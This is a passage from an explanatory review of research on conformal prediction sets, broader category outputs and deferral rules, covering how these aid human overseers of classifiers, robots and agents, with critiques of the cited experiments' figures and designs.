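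Reducing harm requires longer sets, which lower accuracy. In the invented figures above, raising coverage from 95% to 99% would keep harm to at most 1% but lower accuracy from 87% to 79%. In tests on the noisy photographs, Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that removed any options caused some harm, and that the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The trade-off looked similar with five classifiers, whose own accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%, and it also appeared in the choices people made in the strict-use experiment.

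Whether 2% harm is acceptable depends on more than the average. At 95% coverage, the ecologist in the example would gain about 130 right answers and lose 20. That seems worthwhile for a wildlife survey, but it is harder to defend to a patient whose doctor had the right diagnosis and couldn't enter it. The definition of harm also counts every mistake as equally bad, so limiting harm doesn't ensure that the worst mistakes are rare.

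### The best set may leave out the likeliest answer

If the aim is to make the person more accurate, conformal sets may not be the right ones to show. They add labels in the model's order of probability, whereas the ideal set also depends on which labels the person confuses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example, adapted here to animals. The true probabilities are coyote 0.40, wolf 0.35 and lynx 0.25. When shown all three names, the ecologist guesses at random if the animal is a coyote. If it is a wolf or a lynx, the ecologist is right 60% of the time and otherwise says "coyote".

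A conformal method can return "coyote", "coyote, wolf" or "coyote, wolf, lynx". Of these, the set of all three is best for the ecologist, with an accuracy of 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.49. The best set overall is "wolf, lynx", which leaves out coyote, the most probable animal, but gives an accuracy of 0.60 because the ecologist never confuses wolves and lynxes.

A set chosen for the person using it no longer shows how uncertain the model is. An ecologist who read "wolf, lynx" as a list of the most likely animals would be badly misled, and one who had to choose from it would be wrong whenever the animal was a coyote. Tuning α already weakens the link between the set and the model's uncertainty, and choosing each set for the person weakens it much more.

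The best set is also hard to compute. With 16 labels there are 65,535 non-empty sets, and the number roughly doubles with every extra label. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the proof, two labels are linked if the person never confuses them. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can solve every case, or even guarantee an answer reasonably close to the best.

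Typical cases are easier. Their greedy method takes the model's top k labels for each value of k, adds whichever label raises the estimated accuracy most (or lowers it least), and keeps the best set it meets along the way. In their experiments it performed as well as checking every set. The next table gives accuracy on the noisy photographs, for simulated people who make the mistakes that real people made alone:

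| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of the gain comes from holding people to any reasonable set. On the photographs, choosing the set to suit the person adds at most 1.4 points, even though the simulated people behave exactly as the greedy method assumes. The advantage was nearly five points in some tests on artificial data with less reliable simulated people. The small gain on the photographs hardly justifies using sets that an overseer can't take at face value.

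### Narrowing actions in a game

The same approach can limit what people do as well as what they say. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested it with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and then the fire may spread. An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile. The player can choose only tiles whose score is close enough to the best score, and the rest appear faded.

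A setting between 0 and 1 determines how close a tile's score must be to the top score for the player to be offered that tile. At 1 the player can choose any tile, and near 0 the only option is usually the agent's top-scoring tile. The other tiles' scores also get a small random boost, which makes average results change gradually with the setting. A search for a good setting can therefore test a few values and rule out the ranges around those that give poor results.

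With the best setting, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played freely and 2.31% higher than the agent's own. The reward is roughly the negative of the number of tiles lost, so the first figure suggests that players lost about 30% fewer tiles. The agent was far better than unaided players, and most of the players' improvement came from blocking moves the agent rated poorly. The players themselves added the 2.31%, which is statistically clear but small, and may be slightly overstated because the best setting was picked after seeing the results.

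The game doesn't show that people need to be restricted, because no group both saw the agent's preferred tiles and was free to choose others. A designer who cared only about the score could also let the agent play alone and score almost as well. The reason to keep a person in such a system has to be that the person can notice things the agent can't, but in this game the agent had the same information as the players.

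### Letting the person go first

Other designs begin with the person's own judgement. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person proposes a set and the AI system revises it by removing unlikely labels and adding likely ones. The user sets a maximum for how often the system may remove the true label when the person had included it, and a minimum for how often it must add the true label when the person had missed it.

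The smallest sets that meet both limits use one probability threshold for keeping the person's labels and another for adding new ones. Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 for keeping and 0.40 for adding, and an ecologist proposes "wolf, cat" for Case A. The method keeps wolf (0.33), drops cat (0.01) and adds coyote (0.42), so the final set is "coyote, wolf". It would also have kept dog (0.17) if the ecologist had proposed it. The method thus treats the person's opinion as evidence, which an ordinary conformal set does not use.

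On the noisiest photographs, sets of the two labels people chose most often contained the true label 80% of the time. After the system revised these sets, coverage rose to 90% and the average size fell from 2 labels to 1.49. The classifier alone needed 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The printed results give 0.70 as the share of missed true labels that the system was allowed to leave out, but the coverage fits only if 0.70 is the share it had to add, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

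In a test with artificial patient records, GPT-5 raised the coverage of one-diagnosis proposals from 71% to 91%, and its revised sets averaged 1.59 diagnoses. GPT-4o, a weaker model, needed an average of 2.84 diagnoses to reach 90%. The proposals came from a rule-based diagnostic program, not doctors. No live person proposed a set or made a decision from a revised one in any of the tests, so the tests show that the sets improved but don't show whether people would make better decisions with them.

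*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses several experts but still restricts them to the options in the set. The experts first answer freely. The system then uses their records to choose whom to consult, the chosen experts answer again from the set, and the majority decides. In simulations with five experts and photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 98.1 to 98.5%, depending on the classifier, compared with about 95.2% for one expert alone. The sets missed the true label in at most about one case in a thousand, so the restriction rarely forced an error. But they often contained four to six of the ten labels, and sets with a similar share of the labels would hardly be practical for thousands of species.

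The selection rule drops every expert whose first answer lies outside the set. This is a drawback for oversight, because when the set omits the right answer, the rule excludes the experts who know it. Paat and Shen also assume that experts make mistakes independently, though they acknowledge this may not be true.

A conversation leaves the person more control. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) lets the person and the AI system exchange sets and messages until the person decides to stop. The user defines what counts as harm, which could be leaving out a true answer that the person currently proposes, has proposed twice in a row, or has ever proposed. After each problem, the software receives the true answer and adjusts its thresholds to include more labels after an error and slightly fewer otherwise.

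The share of problems with a harmful omission is then at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), where ε is the user's limit, T is the number of problems so far and η is the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.1, the share exceeds the limit by at most 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 problems. This holds however people behave, even if they change their habits in response to the system. The bound applies to what the system leaves out of its sets, not to what the person finally decides.

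Noorani and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 people and 1,000 problems. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of one kind it contained. They then saw the AI system's set, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised their guess. In the version with a 5% limit on harm, people whose first range was right abandoned the right answer in 5.1% of cases when the system's set included it, and in 35.3% when the set did not. Some of this difference may come from the pictures, since a picture that misleads the model may also be hard for people. But the researchers also assigned people at random to versions with different limits, and those with a 30% limit abandoned right answers more often than those with a 5% limit.

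These participants were free not to follow the system. Counterfactual harm can therefore occur without strict use, and people who are free to disagree with the system may still follow it.

### Accuracy and the power to overrule

The case for strict use is strongest where the system works as it did in calibration. If coverage falls, overseers held to the sets become less accurate and can't correct for it. In the earlier example, sets contained the right animal in only 58% of night-time photographs, so an ecologist held to them could be right at most 58% of the time. An ecologist who was free to go outside the sets, and could identify half of the missed animals, would gain 21 right answers per 100 photographs. That freedom would improve accuracy overall unless the ecologist also rejected the right answer in more than 36% of the sets that contained it, compared with 2.6% when coverage was 95%.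 The system has no label for foxes, so an ecologist held to its sets would have to misidentify any fox.

Strict use can also hide the failure, because every recorded answer then lies inside the set. A manager who checked the sets against those records would find perfect coverage, and a developer who retrained the model on them would teach it its own mistakes. Only separate labelling by people who haven't seen the sets would reveal the problem. When overseers may answer outside the set, a rise in such answers is a warning that something has changed.

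Straitouri and colleagues compare their 2022 design to aircraft systems that limit what a pilot can do in normal flight, and they accept that an expert may need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This exception is hard to reconcile with their reason for restricting people, which is that people are poor judges of when to trust a system. An overseer has to make that same judgement to know when to switch it off. An override that takes some effort and requires a written reason might still stop people from casually going outside a set that contains the right answer, while letting them do so when the set is wrong. None of these experiments tested such an override, and the "Other" option in the lenient version required no reason.

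The evidence supports strict use for sorting large numbers of photographs, where coverage is checked regularly and a mistake does little harm. It is much weaker for an overseer whose job is to catch the system's failures, because the experiment compared the two rules only while the system was working as designed. An overseer who can't reject the whole set also can't reasonably be blamed when every option in it is wrong.

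## Do people understand and prefer broader categories?

There is little direct evidence on this question. None of the experiments described so far showed people a broader category in place of a list, and in the Selective Abstraction tests a language model rather than a person judged the broader wording more useful. Den Hengst and colleagues collected human preferences about HCC, the method that mixes broad and specific names, but only from the researchers themselves.

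The study compared HCC's outputs with ordinary conformal lists on 500 randomly chosen inputs for which the two differed. The published percentages imply that these were 250 Wikipedia abstracts and 250 ImageNet photographs, and that about four people judged each one.

| Inputs | Preferred HCC | Preferred the list | No preference | HCC's share of stated preferences | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
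| Text | 52.4% | 40.2% | 7.4% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Images | 57.9% | 24.0% | 18.1% | 71% | 0.53 |

The study's headline figures, 57% and 71%, exclude judgements of "no preference". The researchers often disagreed with each other, as measured by kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree. The significance test also treated every judgement as independent, although several people judged the same input. When each input is counted once, by majority, HCC wins 126 to 90 on text and 126 to 35 on images. The preference for HCC is therefore solid on images, at least among these judges, and modest on text.

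The researchers all preferred "lizard" to a list of four lizards for a photograph of a whiptail. For a photograph of a ram, they all preferred the list "ram, big horn" to "bovid", the family that includes sheep and cattle. For a tape player, the options were a list of about 80 names and "whole", a category near the top of the WordNet tree, and nobody preferred either. In general, they preferred short lists to categories, and categories to long lists of similar things, unless the category was as vague as "object".

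These judges had designed HCC, knew its taxonomies and could usually recognise its output because it was shorter. They also didn't have to make any decisions using the output. A category is quicker to read than a list, but a reader may not notice how many more possible answers it includes. On ImageNet, HCC's shorter outputs covered nearly eight times as many leaves as the lists did, and someone who had to act on the output might well have minded that. In the experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people rated prediction sets as more useful than single answers but were no more accurate with them. Den Hengst and colleagues call their study preliminary and suggest a larger one on a realistic task.

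### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Psychologists have studied a similar choice between narrow and broad numerical estimates. Yaniv and Foster told people that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent chose "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the true number.

Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, describe a version closer to the overseer's position. Participants imagined being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later learns the truth. One aide put federal spending on education at $20 to 40 billion and the other at $18 to 20 billion, and the actual figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then chose which aide to consult in future. A formula predicted their choices by weighing the width of each estimate against its error relative to that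 width.

People both prefer and give overly narrow answers. In a later study, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions by choosing a scale, such as centuries, decades or single years, and marking one interval on it. Only 55% of the intervals contained the true answer. Yaniv and Foster asked another 43 students for intervals they were 95% sure of. These weren't significantly wider than the first group's, and 43% of them contained the true answer.

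The width of an interval did give some indication of its error. In the first group, 80% of the answers were either right or off by about the width of the interval, so someone who named a decade was rarely wrong by a century. This fits Yaniv and Foster's view of precision as a signal of the likely error, not a strict limit. If overseers read "canine" in the same way, they may take it to mean "a canine or something close to one", which is much weaker than the intended meaning of a set with 95% coverage.

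The preference for narrow answers probably applies only partly to AI systems. The estimate of 140–150 missed by nine countries, which is close enough for most purposes, but a ranger who has to warn farmers about wolves isn't helped by a near miss like "coyote". The rejected estimate was also 25 times as wide as the other, so the result doesn't show that people would reject a slightly broader answer. And participants knew the truth when they chose, while an overseer usually doesn't. But one proposed explanation for the preference does seem to fit AI systems. Listeners notice immediately how specific an answer is, but learn whether it was right only later, if at all. A system that gives a broader answer when it is unsure could therefore make a poor first impression even if it is more reliable.

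People may prefer no answer to a very vague one. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be. Those who knew little often gave answers that were more specific than their confidence justified, because an answer they could be confident in would have been almost uninformative. People could avoid this problem when they were allowed to answer "don't know". The study tested how people give answers, not how they receive them, but it suggests that an ecologist might prefer "unknown" to "carnivore".

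### Which level people find natural

Yaniv and Foster speculated that people store dates and quantities at several levels of detail, much as they store everyday categories. One level of category has a special status, and Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) call it the basic level in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. "Chair" is at the basic level, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below it.

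Two hundred students listed the attributes of things named at each level of generality, and seven judges then corrected the lists. No attribute on the final list applied to all furniture. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged seven attributes each, and more specific types such as kitchen chairs averaged only 7.8. A basic-level name such as "chair" therefore conveys most of what people know about an object.

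People also recognise things fastest at the basic level. In another experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. When the name was correct, they took an average of 535 milliseconds to respond to basic-level names, 591 to broader names and 659 to narrower ones. When other students named pictures freely, 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were basic-level names. They preferred these names even when each picture came from a different broad category, so that "fruit" or "tool" would have been enough to tell the pictures apart.

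Hearing a basic-level name beforehand helped people detect a picture hidden in visual noise, but hearing a broader name didn't. An overseer who reads "canine" before looking again at a dark or blurred photograph may therefore get less help than one who reads "wolf" or "dog".

The height of the basic level varies across a taxonomy. For these students, who lived in a city, "bird", "fish" and "tree" were already basic. Rosch and colleagues note that mammals are an exception, because people think of them one level lower, as dogs or cats. Software that backs off from "song sparrow" to "bird" would therefore arrive at a word people already use, while backing off from "coyote" to "canine" or "carnivore" would end up above the basic level. This may partly explain why "lizard" did well with the HCC researchers and "bovid" did badly, but two examples aren't enough to be sure.

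The names people prefer also depend on their expertise. One of Rosch's participants, a former aircraft mechanic, could list many more attributes of aeroplanes than the others, including differences between types. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, used specific names as often as basic-level ones and recognised things just as quickly by them. A zoologist may therefore understand "canine" but mind losing the species names more than a member of the public would. However, these experiments measured how people name and recognise things they can see clearly, not how well they make decisions when given only a category.

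### When the model's confusions don't follow the taxonomy

A broad category such as "canine" suggests that the system is unsure only about which kind of canine the animal is. If the system actually confuses animals from different branches of the category tree, that impression is wrong, even when the reader knows the word well.

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2024) offers a way to check whether a model's confusions match a human taxonomy. It adds up the model's probabilities through the taxonomy, as the climbing rule does, and measures the uncertainty at each level by its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly and zero when one label has all of it. The confusions match the taxonomy if moving up a level removes most of the entropy. In Case A, the entropy falls from 1.88 bits among the six animals to 0.40 bits between canines and felines. In Case B, where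 coyote and lynx were the two leading candidates, it falls from 1.99 bits to 0.98. That is almost as uncertain as a coin toss, so naming either family would understate the model's uncertainty.

The researchers applied the method to a classifier for CIFAR-100, whose categories belong to 20 broader groups. Most of the model's mistakes confused categories from different groups. For one photograph, it divided its probability among kinds of tree, which is harmless if "tree" is a specific enough answer. For another, the candidates included an elephant and a mushroom, perhaps because both are grey. For a third, they were shark, whale and dolphin. All three are large sea animals, but the taxonomy puts sharks with the fish and the other two with the aquatic mammals.

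Suppose the probabilities for that third photograph were whale 0.45, shark 0.35 and dolphin 0.20. Software with a threshold of 0.60 would answer "aquatic mammal", because whale and dolphin total 0.65. That answer includes the dolphin but excludes the shark, even though the shark is more probable. A list with a cut-off of 0.15 would show all three. Calibration can keep wrong answers to a promised rate on average, but someone who reads "aquatic mammal" has no reason to consider a shark.

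A second measure, concept co-confusion, finds the pairs of labels that a model mixes up most often. It gives more weight to a split of 0.4 and 0.6 between two labels than to one of 0.1 and 0.9. A developer could use it before release to decide where the software should show a list or where the taxonomy needs another grouping, such as large sea animals. Boggust and colleagues interviewed seven specialists in language models and medical coding while they used the tool. The interviews covered inspecting models and data, so they don't show whether people make better decisions with broader categories.

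### A camera trap for insects

Some systems already give broader answers in the field, as the Wildlife Insights rule did for mammals and birds. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for insects, trained on images from 1,801 videos recorded at grassland sites in Germany. Its 34 groups form a taxonomy with up to five levels, from "insect" or "arachnid" down to families such as hoverflies. The software finds the most likely path through the taxonomy and gives the most specific group on that path with confidence above 0.6. If no group passes 0.6, it gives the top-level group anyway.

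| Level | Images with a label at this level | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 76,384 | 100% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 73,805 | 93.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 66,046 | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 42,676 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| 5 (most specific) | 38,377 | 92.5% | 82.3% |

Below the top level, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 80–87% to 85–92%, but reduced the share answered from 93–98% to 77–89%. The threshold has no conformal guarantee.

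The 98.8% accuracy at the broadest level is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the images show insects. The software labelled about 84% of the arachnid images "insect", so its broadest answer was usually wrong for arachnids, even though a reader would probably assume that answer is the safest. For insects, the broadest answer was right but gave an entomologist with an insect trap very little information.

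Backing off also works only if the model's confidence drops when it is wrong. The model was too confident on images of Sepsidae, a family of small flies, so the software gave an answer at the most specific level for 95% of them but named the right family in only 13%. In 99% of its mistakes, it named another family in the same broader group, so a less specific answer would nearly always have been right.

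For wasps, giving the next broader category would rarely have helped, since only 2% of the mistakes were within the wasps' broader group. The model misclassified 9% of the wasp images as hoverflies, which look like wasps but are flies. The narrowest category in this taxonomy that contains both is "insect". An entomologist would learn far more from "wasp or hoverfly". Mahfoud and colleagues measured only the classifier's accuracy and didn't test how people use its answers.

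### How to compare lists with categories

A direct test would show people the same photographs and randomly assign them to see a list, a category or both. Some photographs should be like Case A, where the list and the category include the same animals, so any difference in people's decisions must come from the wording. Others should be like Case B, where a single category has to include more animals than the list. With both outputs calibrated to the same coverage, these photographs would show how much the extra breadth harms people's decisions.

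Participants should be told how bad each kind of mistake would be, then make decisions such as whether to warn farmers about wolves or whether to count a picture in a survey of wild cats. The label "canine" helps with the warning only if participants remember that wolves are canines. Counting steps in the label tree, as Zhang and colleagues did for image labels, would be a poor main score here because it assumes that the number of steps matches how bad a mistake is.

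After each decision, participants could mark every animal they thought the output allowed, since some people may take "canine" to mean a dog and others may include foxes. The outputs should be wrong as often as their stated coverage implies. The participants should include both ecologists and members of the public, who may differ in which names they find natural.

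## When should an uncertain system ask a person to decide?

In the experiments above, a person made every decision. That is impractical for a survey with a million photographs, so a developer may want the system to handle clear cases alone. A simple rule is for the system to act when the prediction set has one member and ask a person otherwise. With the cut-off from the 19 calibration photographs, the software would record the lynx in sharp daylight without asking and send Case A, whose set contains three canines, to the ecologist.

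### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tested this rule on robots that follow instructions in everyday language. One instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model (mostly PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023) reads a description of the scene and proposes four different actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
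2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five letters become the options' scores. Scoring whole sentences works badly because length affects a sentence's probability.
3. Split conformal prediction keeps every option that passes a cut-off, calculated from 400 scenarios with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. The person can stop the robot if the right option is missing, or supply the action if the right option is E.

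If the set contains the right option, the robot does the right thing, because either that is the only option or the person picks it. The plan can fail only when the set omits the right option, so 85% coverage guarantees that at least 85% of plans succeed. The researchers loosened the cut-off slightly, which lets more options into the sets, so that this guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

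An 85% guarantee for each step would be too weak for longer tasks. With five independent steps, all five sets would contain the right option only 44% of the time. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the lowest probability given to the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the task scores 0.3. Any cut-off low enough to include 0.3 also includes the other two, so the robot can apply the same cut-off at every step without knowing what comes later.

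The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. In a task with several steps, even a correct answer may not be enough for the proof to hold. For example, if either of two drinks would be acceptable, the person has to pick the one the model ranks higher, because the calibration examples followed the same rule.

The next table shows the results with real robots. "Summed set" is a simpler method that adds options until their total probability passes a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

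| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Average set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Summed set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Summed set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
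| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Asking for help made the plans much better, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the summed sets. But the kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, well below the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot can carry it out.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot interrupts people either. In the food-sorting test, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. In a test without a robot, the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

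These figures don't include human mistakes, because the researchers assumed that people would help faithfully. If people answered 5% of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly, its planning success would fall by up to three percentage points. The loss could be larger if being asked in two cases out of three made people careless.

KnowNo aims for the smallest average set, which isn't the same as the fewest interruptions. For example, two sets of two options have the same average size as a set of one and a set of three, but they lead to two interruptions instead of one. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces more single-option sets while keeping the average size small. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) aims directly to minimize how often the agent asks for support, subject to a limit on how often it acts alone when support would have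 helped.

### When a single answer is wrong

If a set with several options omits the right one, a careful person can stop the robot, but if a set's only option is wrong, the robot does the wrong thing without asking. The accuracy of single-option sets therefore matters most for safety, and ordinary coverage doesn't guarantee it.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, show this with an example, applied here to 1,000 machine parts that are either sound or faulty:

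| | Both labels | One label, right | One label, wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 800 | 100 | 90% |
| Program B | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

Program A decides 900 cases alone and gets 89% of them right. Program B decides only 100 alone and gets them all wrong. Both have 90% marginal coverage, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one, which offsets errors on the cases the program decides alone.

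When there are only two labels, a developer can calculate the error rate of the single-member sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, start from the fact that an empty set always misses and a set with both labels never does. All other errors must fall on single-member sets, so their error rate is

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-member sets.

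If α is 10%, 2% of sets are empty and 40% have one label, then 20% of the single-label sets are wrong. The developer can measure the shares of empty and single-label sets without new labelled cases. But the calculation requires the actual long-run error rate, which may be higher than α if the program was calibrated only once. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had not accounted for this.

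Dividing α by the share of single-member sets gives only an upper limit on the error rate when the system acts alone, because with more than two labels, longer sets can also leave out the correct label. With an α of 15%, the kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of cases, so its guarantee would still hold if 45% of those choices were wrong.

The real figure was probably much lower, because single-member sets usually come from confident predictions. In a test on seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that these sets contained the correct condition more often than the target required. They point out that this higher accuracy comes from the classifier's own confidence scores, and that conformal prediction adds no control over it.

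They recommend selective classification instead. The developer uses labelled calibration cases to find a confidence threshold above which the top answer is right at least, say, 95% of the time. Because the calibration cases are a random sample, this guarantee holds with a probability that the developer chooses in advance. The method directly limits errors in the cases the system handles alone, but it needs enough labelled cases above the threshold. On images of tissue samples, rejecting more than about 40% of cases didn't raise the accuracy the developer could promise with 1,000 calibration images, but it did with 10,000.

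Similar guarantees exist for sets with several members. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) describes how to build prediction sets whose coverage holds among the cases a selection rule picks out.

### Sending some cases to the expert first

KnowNo builds a set and then decides whether to ask. Babbar and colleagues, who also compared sets with single answers, proposed a deferral rule that makes this decision before showing a set. Their classifier has an extra output, "defer", which it learns to use on images that the expert is likely to label correctly. When this output scores highest, the expert sees the image without suggestions. Otherwise, the expert sees a prediction set.

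If the classifier would defer an image to a person, the developer also removes that image from the calibration set. As with separate cut-offs for day and night, the coverage guarantee then applies specifically to the images that get a prediction set.

Removing hard cases can make the cut-off stricter. Suppose the rule defers the four highest-scoring of the 19 photographs used earlier. With a 90% target, the cut-off falls from 0.85 to 0.60, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set. Case A would then get the single answer "coyote", at 42%, unless the rule deferred it too.

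On CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of the images reduced the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36 at the same 90% target. The classifier's top answer was right for 73% of the remaining images, compared with 65% of all images. Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that sets shrink whenever deferral lowers the classifier's average loss. The measured reduction is better evidence than the proof, because the cut-off depends on the worst-scoring cases and a lower average loss doesn't ensure a stricter cut-off.

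They then tested the rule on 60 people recruited online, who each labelled 15 photographs. Half saw ordinary sets for all 15. The other half saw smaller sets for 12 photographs and, for the remaining three, a message that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the decision to them.

| | Ordinary sets | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy, the 12 with sets in both groups | 81% | 88% |
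| Usefulness, out of 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The overall gain in accuracy was statistically clear, but the gain on the 12 photographs was borderline. The choice of photographs also favoured the rule. For each of the 12, both sets contained the right label and the deferral rule's set was smaller, while for the other three, the ordinary set omitted the right label. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the rule works as intended, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

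On those three photographs, people who saw the ordinary sets chose one of the wrong labels in them 93% of the time. One set, for a picture of a forest, offered willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. Deferral removed these misleading suggestions, but the published averages imply that people working without them were right only about 28% of the time. Asking a person helps only if the person can answer, and a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for people.

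### Agents in 2026

An organisation can also decide in advance which tasks a system should handle alone. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a score for this that needs no access to a model's internal probabilities. The software asks the system each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks them by frequency. A person then checks the most common answer to each of 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of questions, so 90 right out of 99 gives 90%.

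GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 94.6% on school mathematics but 69.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A company that required a score of at least 90% could let the model answer school mathematics questions on its own and have people check its answers to programming problems.

The same samples can produce prediction sets, but these have two weaknesses as a signal to ask for help. If all ten answers agree, the set has one member even when that answer is wrong, as Gemma's birth year for Harold Urey was. And if the right answer never appears in the samples, no set built from them can contain it. GPT-4.1 found no working program for 27% of the HumanEval problems in 20 attempts, and coverage was 70.7% against a 90% target. The theorem behind the method handles such cases with an infinitely large set, which doesn't help an overseer.

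The paper tests only single questions, although its title includes the word "agents". An agent that takes many steps would need to be calibrated on whole tasks, as in the robot study by Ren and colleagues.

*Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction sets to the choices a scientific agent makes during a project, including whether the evidence is sufficient, what to do next and whether an advisor should review the work. A small language model reads a summary of the project and gives each option a probability, and split conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of options. An advisor could then look at a few alternatives instead of one recommendation.

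The sets contained 1.5 options on average, 57.4% fewer than the 3.6 for the same model trained without the project summary. Coverage was about 97% for both. The sets were smaller because the summary helped the model, not because the method of building them improved. The calibration data came from two research fields and the test data from another, so the usual coverage guarantee doesn't apply, although coverage held up in this test.

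It is less clear whether the sets contained good choices. Fixed rules generated all 2,000 cases and their "right" answers, and no scientist used the sets. The model matched the rules in every test case on whether to involve an advisor or ask the user to confirm. But an independent model that judged 60 cases from an earlier version without seeing the answers agreed with the rules on only 15, about as many as expected by chance. So a small set that reliably contains the rules' answer may still omit the option an experienced scientist would choose.

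## Do the findings hold for medical professionals and for all groups?

Most participants in the experiments above were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Doctors are a better test of prediction sets because they already reason with lists. A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which the doctor shortens through examination and tests. A list from an AI system should fit easily into that work, but it may add nothing if an experienced doctor has already thought of every condition on it.

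### Cardiologists reading heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and different conditions can produce similar traces. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) divided 62 cardiologists into two groups. One saw a single suggested diagnosis for each trace, and the other saw a set of possible diagnoses.

Cardiologists shown prediction sets were more accurate than those shown single diagnoses, particularly on complex cases (a Cohen's d of 0.53) and among those with less than ten years' experience (0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with single diagnoses. This is the best evidence yet that sets can help professionals more than single answers do. Members of the public gained no such advantage on ordinary photographs.

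Written explanations of the advice improved accuracy further (d = 0.62). According to Carreiro (2024), who presented the results for Fraunhofer Portugal, human experts wrote these explanations, which helped only on more complex cases. The researchers also simulated the system that participants thought they were using (a "Wizard of Oz" design). The experiment therefore shows how cardiologists respond to prediction sets, but a working classifier might produce worse sets.

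In an older experiment that also measured confidence, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors in training, half of them in cardiology, read the same 100 traces three times. In one round the doctors had no advice. In another they saw one proposed diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half the traces. In the last round they chose from four diagnoses, exactly one of which was right.

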